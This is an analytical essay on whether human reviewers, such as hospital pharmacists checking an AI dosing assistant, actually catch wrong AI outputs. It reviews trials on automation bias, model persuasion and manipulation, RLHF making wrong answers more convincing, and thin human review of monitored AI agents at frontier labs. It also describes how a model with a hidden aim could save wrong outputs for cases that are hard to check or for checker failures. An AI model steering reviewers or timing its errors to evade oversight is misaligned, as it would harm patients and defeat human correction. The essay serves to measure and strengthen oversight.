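Researchers knew about the problem before language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, compared with 45.5% for very experienced ones. When it was right, every group rated about 80% correctly. These rates do not apply to a working clinic, because the AI was simulated and the experiment deliberately built trust before introducing errors.

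Some evidence from real care suggests that doctors do not simply copy a model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. Software did little better than chance at telling their notes from those of specialists who had no chatbot. The two groups also did not differ significantly in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans.

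This result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how often doctors caught wrong outputs. It would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if they had copied it and it mostly wrote what they would have written anyway. Distinguishing these possibilities would require finding the assessments that were wrong and checking what the doctors did with them.

### Lay users who lose the right answer

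The best evidence on lay users comes from a British trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 1,298 adults read medical scenarios, listed the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

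The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, which was worse than the group without a model. Both groups performed about the same at choosing what to do.

People often left out symptoms, so the models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. People then left relevant conditions out of their final answers even when the models had named them. Command R+ named a relevant condition most often, but people left it out of their final answers in more than half of those conversations.

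People dropped right and wrong suggestions at similar rates, which matters when measuring a catch rate. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed about 40% fewer, an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of those were correct.

A developer who planted wrong suggestions and counted only how many of them users rejected could report a catch rate of around 40%. But someone who rejected 40% of all suggestions at random would get the same score. The developer therefore has to include correct suggestions in the test as well, and report how often users reject them.

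Users could see no sign of some errors. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, advice that could easily seem sensible to someone with a bad headache. A few participants did better. One appeared to hold back a symptom to test whether the model's suggestions fitted it. This was a clever independent check, but nobody had told the others to try it.

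The three models are now old, and newer ones may produce better questions and clearer conclusions. A developer can't assume that this solves the problem, because people failed to use right answers that the models had given them.

The developer also can't save money by replacing the people with software. Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with real people's results on the same scenarios.

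### Advice outside medicine

A company that uses a model for business advice cannot use dermatologists' catch rate to estimate how often its own managers will stop a wrong output. Managers check different kinds of claims, and they often have no test like a biopsy that later shows who was right. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested models rather than managers, using six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI. Each described a correlation, for example between AI use and some result, that did not establish cause and effect.

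Four leading models from early 2026 each answered 60 prompts that framed the question as academic scrutiny and 60 that asked for practical advice. They included an appropriate warning about cause and effect in 91.7% to 100% of the academic answers, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% of the practical ones. When the prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one, only one of 200 answers included the warning. A one-sentence follow-up asking the model to reconsider the causal relationships restored the warning in 71.4% to 100% of cases.

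Okumura's experiment had no human reviewers, so it did not measure a catch rate, but it does show how a company could overestimate its own. If the company tested its managers on careful, academic-style answers, the models' warnings would help them spot the weak evidence. At work, the same managers would ask what to do and get a confident plan without those warnings. As with doctors who take advice, the test questions should come from real queries.

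Okumura also cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 synthesis of research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to attend to. Testing in a quiet room may therefore overestimate how often a busy manager stops wrong outputs, as much as it does for a busy pharmacist.

### When the model is better than its reviewer

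A hospital could fairly reply that doctors in these trials did better with AI than without it. In Chanda's trial, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent reviews in which clinicians with a language model outperformed those without one on average, though the effect varied and publication bias may have inflated it.

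This reply supports the top claim in the hospital's safety case, that the assistant does not increase serious dosing errors. A comparison between pharmacists with and without the assistant is the right evidence for that claim, as long as it counts serious errors separately. The comparison doesn't support the smaller claim that harmful recommendations do not reach patients, because an improvement over unaided staff may come entirely from the model's good advice.

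In Chanda's trial, CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more than the physicians got right with its help. Compared with accepting every answer, the physicians' review fixed 31 of CORA's errors but turned 67 of its right answers into wrong decisions. In most of those 67, the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it. The review would still have been worthwhile if the errors it fixed were, on average, more than about 2.2 times as harmful as the ones it added (67 ÷ 31). The trial did not measure harm, so nobody knows whether they were.

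In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Bokov and colleagues describe a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. They also cite a 2026 trial in which AI help improved physicians' diagnoses, but the physicians with AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

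The gap may be growing. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests step by step. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

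The doctors in the comparison were general physicians, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) notes, and a hospital would normally send such hard cases to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) says that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned. Microsoft's figures also don't measure how well these doctors would review the system's answers.

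A rough calculation shows why that would be hard. Suppose the physicians' mistakes on the hardest cases were independent of the system's. Only the physician would be right in about 6% of cases (0.36 × 0.17), and only the system in about 53% (0.83 × 0.64). When the two disagreed and one was right, it would therefore be the physician only about one time in ten. The physicians would also know the right diagnosis for at most 36% of the system's errors. The trials above suggest that the true share would be lower, because people and models tend to fail on the same cases.

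A physician who understood these odds but couldn't tell which disagreements were the exceptions would get the best average accuracy by accepting every answer, and would have a catch rate of zero. A low catch rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer is lazy or badly trained, and pressing the reviewer to disagree more often could make patients worse off.

Reviewers are most likely to catch a wrong output when they have information the model lacks. The designs of Microsoft's simulation and Chanda's trial removed that advantage, because the people and the AI worked from the same written case. A pharmacist can notice that the weight in the record belongs to another patient, or learn from a nurse that the patient vomited the last tablet. With that information, she can catch errors even if the assistant has far more pharmacological knowledge.

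So if the assistant is better than the pharmacist at choosing doses, the hospital should specify which errors she is meant to stop and measure how often she catches them. It might find that she catches most wrong doses caused by an incorrect patient weight but almost none caused by a subtle misjudgment of the disease. The safety case could then give her review some credit for stopping the first kind of error, but would need another safeguard against the second.

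## Measuring whether the model can persuade the reviewer

Even if the pharmacist knows the patient's true weight, a good enough explanation from the assistant might persuade her to approve a wrong dose. A pressure relief valve opens at a set pressure, so an engineer can test it on a bench and expect much the same performance after the plant installs a new boiler. But the pharmacist has to read the text she is checking, and that text influences whether she believes the dose is right. A new version of the assistant could therefore lower her catch rate even if she worked exactly as before.

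### Honest, convincing and steered errors

In an honest error, the model gets the dose wrong and explains it no more persuasively than it explains anything else. Training can make errors more convincing than that, because developers train models partly on people's approval, and people sometimes approve answers that only look right. The model can also produce steered output, which it writes to bring about a particular result, either because someone told it to or because it has an aim its developers did not intend. A model with such an aim could give good doses for months and save a wrong one for a case the pharmacist finds hard to check. A catch rate measured on honest errors is weak evidence that the pharmacist would catch that dose.

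Reviewers may not be able to tell accidental errors from deliberate deception. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations. These students noticed that it was often wrong, but they rated accidental error and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). The model still persuaded 61% of them in the fifth conversation.

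A good record made the model better at persuading students of wrong answers. When it had been right in four conversations with a student and argued for a wrong answer in the fifth, it succeeded 96% of the time. That figure comes from only 24 conversations. The students had been unsure about the questions, so it is closer to a worst case than to an average, but reviewers most need protection on questions like these.

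### The DeepMind manipulation study

Google DeepMind tested steered output on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The nine experiments involved 10,101 people and covered public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a proposed law, how to split money between two funds, or which of two food supplements they preferred. They then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges and gave their opinion again.

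The model had a hidden goal of moving participants in one direction. In one condition, the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent facts. A control group read information cards instead of talking to the model. The cards were also one-sided, so the results measure how much more a conversation achieved than slanted text, and they understate the model's total effect.

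The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means the same odds as with the cards. The first number in each cell is for the model told to manipulate, and the second is for the model given only a goal. An asterisk means the 95% interval includes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Held the same view much more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
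| Acted without paying (signed a petition, asked to see an adviser) | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Committed money | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

In finance, among people who started on the other side, 35% switched after reading the cards, 62% after talking to the model given only a goal, and 65% after talking to the model told to manipulate.

The model affected actions less than beliefs. The share of finance participants who staked a small bonus rose from 52% with the cards to 60% and 62% with the model. They could stake it only on the split they had already chosen, so this may partly measure confidence in their own decision. Beliefs cause harm only when people act on them, so a safety case could cite the weaker effect on actions as reassurance. That reassurance applies less to the pharmacist, who can act on a belief much more easily than these participants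 because she approves a dose with one click and gives up nothing of her own.

The health results are weak evidence that a hospital's assistant would be unpersuasive. The cards in that domain were presented as focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to beat them. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects. An odds ratio below 1 means only that the cards did better than the model, and 41% of participants who had preferred the other supplement still switched after talking to the model when it was given only a goal.

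Results also varied by country. Twenty-two of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States showed a significant difference. A developer who tested only British participants would have had little basis for claims about Indian participants.

### What a low rate of manipulation shows

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. In the policy conversations, at least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a goal.

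The cues do not seem to account for most of the persuasion. With the cards, 31% of participants who started on the other side of the policy question changed sides. The model told to manipulate raised this by about 18 percentage points, and the model with fewer cues raised it by 14. If the gain had shrunk in proportion to the cues, the second figure would have been about 5. The two conditions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to persuade less, while those that disparaged some other group or cast doubt on outside sources tended to persuade more.

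This does not prove that instructions to manipulate are harmless. In the health conversations, they raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether extra cues explain that rise.

The count is also uncertain. A language model did the counting, and its labels matched expert labels on about 95% of clear examples but other human labels on only 57% of a set chosen for its borderline cases. Two developers could report quite different rates for the same model because they classified borderline cases differently.

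A low rate of manipulative behaviour, cited in a safety case, is evidence about how the model argues. This matters in its own right because manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. But a low rate does not show that reviewers will reject the model's wrong outputs. For example, an assistant could persuade a reviewer to approve a bad dose by mentioning three true facts in its favour and leaving out a fourth that counts against it, without using any manipulative cues.

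### Why facts persuade, including false ones

The best evidence on what persuades people comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models and measured how far their opinions moved. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence made more difference. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive.

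Telling the models to use information also made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions, compared with 62% under this one. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, because when the researchers told another model to fabricate, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. People seem to respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong.

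A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested this by slowing the model down. Without that limit, AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

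Participants were poor at detecting the false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

These results create a problem for the rules on independent review, under which developers should show reviewers the basis for a recommendation. In the dermatology trial, physicians accepted wrong answers more often when a source seemed to support them, and a long explanation may mislead reviewers just because it contains many claims. The hospital could limit the assistant's output to the dose, the guideline it relied on and the patient data it used, and test whether pharmacists catch more errors that way. The political experiments make this worth trying, but they concerned opinions on policy and may not apply to doses. A shorter explanation might also leave out the detail that would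 have exposed a mistake.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training could make wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains a model to produce answers that people, or software imitating them, rate highly. They asked people to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, and computer programs it wrote, before and after this training.

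The training barely improved the answers but made evaluators approve more of the wrong ones. On one version of the reading task, they approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. On the programming task, approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the training code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The software that scored the answers was not given the passages. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by making its answers sound convincing. When the critics fixed these problems in one version of the reading task and used a newer model, training raised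 accuracy from 49% to 72%.

A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories, and that real reviewers often don't have time to check a long document either.

The critics make the stronger case about ordinary training, and the 2024 figures should not be cited as its typical effect. But they did not repeat the human part of the study, and they consider the underlying risk plausible. The human results still show that changing the model can sharply lower reviewers' catch rate, even when the task and the kind of reviewer stay the same. The reply also describes a situation that a hospital could easily create. If the hospital trained its assistant on approvals from pharmacists who hadn't opened the patient's record,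 the training would reward doses that look right to someone who hasn't read the record.

Similarly, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding models only for successful persuasion pushed them towards improper tactics. Showing the models examples without such tactics before this training reduced the tactics by 16% to 45%, but the benefit faded as training continued.

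### From paid participants to trained reviewers

Most of these experiments used paid participants recruited online, and a developer could fairly object that a pharmacist is harder to persuade. The DeepMind participants judged funds and supplements that the researchers had invented, and could not leave the browser window to check anything, whereas a pharmacist knows the drugs and has a dosing table. She may also spend only seconds on the assistant's text, while the political conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. Training might also help, since *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that a role-playing exercise about how developers train language models made people harder to persuade.

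Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the risk. The pharmacist may have seen thousands of good recommendations before the bad one. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the model with a perfect record won 80% of its disagreements in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. Those students also learned the right answer each time, while a pharmacist often never finds out whether a dose she approved was wrong. When Jones and colleagues withheld the answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that was always right, 38%. Ethics rules also stop researchers from exposing participants to the most aggressive manipulation they can produce.

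Expertise protects reviewers less than one might hope. Wen's evaluators were experienced readers and programmers who earned more for correct judgments. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes. In the political experiments of 2026, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. The difference is small, and these figures only compare AI with human persuaders, so they do not show how well better-informed people resist persuasion in general.

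*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether models persuade better than people overall, and results varied widely between studies. Because of this variation, a hospital cannot estimate how well its pharmacists resist persuasion by a model by adjusting a figure measured elsewhere.

### What to measure before claiming independent judgment

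The hospital has to test reviewers like its own on the kind of decisions they make. A bank would need to test loan officers on loan files, and a developer worried about influence on government decisions would need to test officials on policy advice. The test also has to include outputs that are wrong but persuasive, because the assistant's ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot.

To avoid putting patients at risk, the hospital could build a simulated queue from past cases in which the right dose is known. Pharmacists would see correct recommendations mixed with wrong doses, each shown in one of three randomly assigned versions: alone, with the assistant's usual explanation, or with the most convincing explanation the testers can obtain. For the third, testers could copy a method from the 2025 political experiments, in which researchers generated at least a dozen replies and used a second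 model to pick the one most likely to persuade.

Suppose pharmacists catch 70% of wrong doses shown alone, 60% of those shown with the usual explanation, and 30% of those shown with the most convincing explanation testers could produce. The usual explanation then raises the share of wrong doses that reach patients from 30% to 40%, an increase of a third. The safety case can assume a 60% catch rate for honest errors, but it should assume no more than 30% for the hazard that the model steers its reviewer. Even 30% assumes that the testers' best attempt was as convincing as the model's would be.

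If pharmacists can ask the assistant questions on the ward, the test has to let them do so too. In the 2025 political experiments, a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The test should also give pharmacists only the feedback they would get on the ward, since telling them the right answer after every case would teach them when to distrust the assistant.

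A hospital that tests its reviewers only on ordinary mistakes can claim credit for catching those, but it should not claim credit for catching steered output. It should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model, even if the new version makes fewer mistakes.

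## Keeping the review effective under volume, rare errors and fading skill

The hospital's pharmacists might catch 60% of the planted errors in a test in March but far fewer by December, even if each is as careful as before. The hospital may have extended the assistant to more wards without hiring more pharmacists. The developer may have fixed the most common mistakes, so that pharmacists rarely see a wrong dose and stop expecting one. The pharmacists will also have spent nine months approving doses they used to work out themselves, so their skill may have faded.

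### Too many outputs for each reviewer

A pharmacist who needs three minutes to check a dose against the record can check 160 doses in an eight-hour shift. If 400 arrive, she might approve the other 240 at a glance. If she catches 60% of the errors in the doses she checks properly and none in the rest, her catch rate for the whole queue is 24% (0.6 × 160 ÷ 400). A test that gave her enough time to check every dose properly would not reveal this drop.

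AI companies face the same problem on a much larger scale, because they use thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety group Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate from the companies' own disclosures that less than 0.01% of this activity reaches dedicated human safety review. OpenAI's disclosures imply that its monitoring escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions. At Anthropic, automated monitors on the most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 transcripts a week, at most one in a million.

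Anthropic's reviewers see only about one flag in 2,000, after other AI systems have filtered and summarised them. That small share doesn't prove that the review is bad, because software screens nearly everything first and engineers also supervise much of the agents' work as they go. But if the software passed on 30% of the serious cases and people recognised 90% of those, the process would catch only 27% of the serious cases. Nobody outside the companies can supply the real numbers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has not extensively tested the stages in which software condenses the flags and people read them, and OpenAI has yet to develop standards for how reliable its reviewers must be.

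Averages also hide what happens in an emergency. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, a team that reviewed 50 a week would need 100 weeks to clear them. Staff could presumably work faster in a crisis, but they would need to work many times faster. Speed matters because an agent can keep acting while its flagged behaviour awaits review. In one incident disclosed by OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

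### Errors too rare to expect

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and normal ones. When 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts, even though they had practised with feedback and knew the proportion in advance. When blasts were more common, students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms.

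This can happen without boredom. When blasts are rare, a borderline image is probably normal, so someone who wants to be right as often as possible should call it normal. Answering "normal" every time would be correct 90% of the time. Maximizing accuracy is sensible if a missed cancer is no worse than a false alarm, which is rarely true in the settings that need a safety case.

Adding reviewers made the problem worse. When blasts made up 10% of cases, a majority vote of seven students missed more of them than a single student did. If three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of spotting an error, a majority vote has only a 35% chance of catching it (0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6). A hospital could let any one of the three stop a dose, which would raise the chance of catching the error to 78%. It would also produce many more false alarms, and the gain would shrink if the reviewers tended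 to miss the same errors.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A fifth of the ordinary images showed blasts. Users also labelled images with known answers, mixed in with the ordinary ones, and got immediate feedback on them. When a fifth of the known-answer images showed blasts, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts among the ordinary images. When half of the known-answer images showed blasts, individuals missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the share of ordinary images with blasts was still a fifth. Feedback can therefore change how often people expect to see an error.

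Some users gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues used the known-answer images to correct each person's probabilities, averaged nine people's answers, and corrected the average again. The result missed about 9% of blasts and had a false alarm rate of about 3%. Correcting each person's probabilities without averaging them had raised misses to 58%, so the method is of little use to a hospital where one pharmacist checks each dose.

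The rarity of errors also means that a catch rate measured with one model may not hold for a better one. Suppose a new version of the assistant cuts wrong doses from 10% of recommendations to 2%, and the catch rate falls from 50% to 30% because errors are rarer. The share of recommendations that end in a wrong dose still falls, from 5% to 1.4%. But reusing the old catch rate in the safety case would give 1%, and the true figure would be 40% higher.

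### Skills the work no longer exercises

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures that doctors did without the software before and after their clinics introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after, across 1,443 procedures and 19 doctors. If adenomas were equally common among patients in both periods, the doctors had become about a fifth less likely to find one in a patient who had them.

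That condition may not hold, because the study was observational. The later patients may have differed, or the doctors may have made less effort when the software was off. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

A later trial in Norway found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of procedures before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically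 significant once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the earlier study. The trial could also have missed a decline in spotting growths smaller than 5 mm, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer screening, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. A safety case should treat skill loss as something to test for and should not assume either study's rate of decline.

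### How a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

Suppose the hospital adds a second program that screens every dose before the pharmacist sees it. She now catches more errors with less effort, and the safety case states that she will check by hand if the program fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of why that fallback may become less reliable as the program improves. The numbers below come from a simulation, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

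| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Ten periods into the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the model, evidence about an error comes from human skill, the automated checker and a small baseline of 0.25 that anyone would have. These amounts add up to a total, E. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of correct work, then:

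share of errors detected = Φ(√E − 1.645)

Here Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal distribution. The strong checker contributes 16 and the staff's skill has fallen to 0.48, so E is 16.73 and together they detect 99.3% of errors. When the checker fails, E drops to 0.73 and detection to 21.5%. The weak checker contributes only 2.25, but staff who work with it have kept a skill of 5.12, so they can detect 75.0% of errors without it.

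The staff lose skill because practice takes time away from production, and an organisation with a strong checker gains too little from practice to keep providing it. Raising skill from 0.48 to 5.12 would lift detection from 99.3% to about 99.9% with the strong checker running, but from 53% to 87% with the weak one.

In this simulation, the organisation bears the full cost of every error and foresees the loss of skill, so it isn't being careless. The strong checker still leaves it better off. Over a long period that includes checker failures, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one. During the failures, it misses 41.3% with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one.

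These results assume that the organisation plans ahead perfectly, that people and the checker contribute independent evidence, and that staff never defer to a working checker when it is wrong. Some tools make human expertise more valuable, which could reverse the effect. Gan and Gan propose testing the idea by giving a checker to teams in random order and later measuring how well each team detects errors without it.

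The model is still useful to someone judging a safety case, because it shows why a high detection rate with the checker running is no evidence about the fallback. The average over time may not help either, because an AI system with a hidden aim could save its worst outputs for when the checker fails, and the staff in the last row would then miss 78.5% of errors.

An organisation could instead require that its staff always be able to detect at least half of all errors unaided. In the simulation, this raises costs by about 15% with the strong checker and doesn't raise them with the other two. Staff could also become more suspicious during a failure. If they accepted false alarms on 20% of correct work instead of 5%, they would detect 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. Retraining people only after the checker has failed is too late. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and training takes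 four periods to have any effect, they need to start with 1.37 times the skill the job requires (1 ÷ 0.9³).

### Designing the review

The hospital could make the pharmacist enter her own dose before the screen shows the assistant's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that "cognitive forcing", steps that make people think before they accept an answer, can reduce overreliance on AI. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend such steps for high-impact actions. Even with them, reviewers can miss most errors. Every physician in the dermatology trial committed to an answer first, and the catch rate was still about 34%. The trial had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much lower the rate would have been without that step.

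Committing to an answer first can help only when the reviewer's own answer is right. It also takes time, because the pharmacist has to do the work the assistant was meant to save her, and if she is rushed she may type any number to reach the next screen. The hospital could require it for dangerous drugs and for a random sample of the rest. The sample would also continuously record how well pharmacists do unaided, so the hospital could notice fading skill before the assistant or the checker fails.

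She also needs evidence the assistant did not select. In the dermatology trial, physicians caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when one of its sources seemed to support them. With the full patient record and an ordinary dosing table, she could look for what the assistant left out. The trial did not allow reference books, though, so it did not measure how much they would have helped. Reading the record takes longer than reading a summary, and a log can show that she opened it but not that she read it. This check also fails if the record is wrong, or if the assistant took its mistake from the same table she consults.

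Both measures depend on her having time. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a minimum "review budget" for safety-critical decisions, but their paper is a perspective piece and does not test one. More time alone may not be enough, since it wasn't for the programmers in Wen's study. The hospital could find a sensible limit on queue speed by testing pharmacists at several speeds and seeing where the catch rate starts to drop.

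A limit on the queue means hiring more pharmacists or giving some doses later, and a late antibiotic can also harm a patient. So the hospital has to decide in advance what happens to doses over the limit. Doctors and pharmacists could go back to working out those doses without the assistant. If the software instead approves any dose that has waited too long, the limit removes the review on the busiest days.

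Reviewers' authority to refuse also matters. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do it. In their framework, an overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to change it. This rests more on logic than on experiment, because a rejection cannot prevent harm if someone else reverses it. Reviewers with real authority will sometimes reject good treatment by mistake and delay it.

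Reviewers can also have authority that they don't use. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had covertly favoured. That figure overstates the agent's influence if many of them would have chosen the same option anyway, but it should still worry a company that relies on human sign-off.

### Practice without the aid

Some industries require people to keep practising. An American reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. To fly a given type of aircraft, an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days.

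The evidence for such rules is reasonable but mostly observational. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. Counting hours is a crude substitute for testing skill, and organisations sometimes fail even to count hours. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to know how often pilots did so.

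The hospital could have its pharmacists work out doses alone one morning a week and have the software check them afterwards, so that patients still benefit from it. This makes the morning's work slower. It may also prepare pharmacists for the wrong cases, because their checking can fail when the work becomes unfamiliar, for example when the hospital starts using a new drug. Simulated cases can give them some practice with such cases.

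### Planting known errors

None of these measures tells the hospital whether the review still works. For that it can put seeded errors, meaning known mistakes, into the queue and count how many the pharmacists catch. The method is well established elsewhere. American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose contents the regulator knows and they do not. A programme for the hospital could work like this:

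1. List the kinds of wrong dose that the safety case says pharmacists will stop, such as a dose based on another patient's weight or one that ignores kidney disease. If the safety case claims protection against a model that tries to persuade its reviewer, include wrong doses with persuasive explanations.
2. Build test cases from old records, and have two experts independently confirm the right dose for each. Plant one error in some cases and leave the others correct. Without the correct ones, a pharmacist who rejected everything would get a perfect score.
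3. Attach each case to a fictitious patient and block the dispensing system from releasing the drug. Test the block before using the first case, and give someone outside the queue a list of the cases and the power to cancel them.
4. Insert the cases at random times, including nights and the ends of shifts, and keep them rare. If 20 of the 1,000 real doses in a week are wrong, five planted errors raise the share of wrong doses from 2% to about 2.5%. Fifty would raise it to almost 7% and could make pharmacists more alert than they would normally be.
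5. Score what would have happened to the patient. A rejection counts only if it would have held and led to the right dose in time. Report the results separately for each kind of error and each shift, with enough cases to support the rate the hospital wants to claim.
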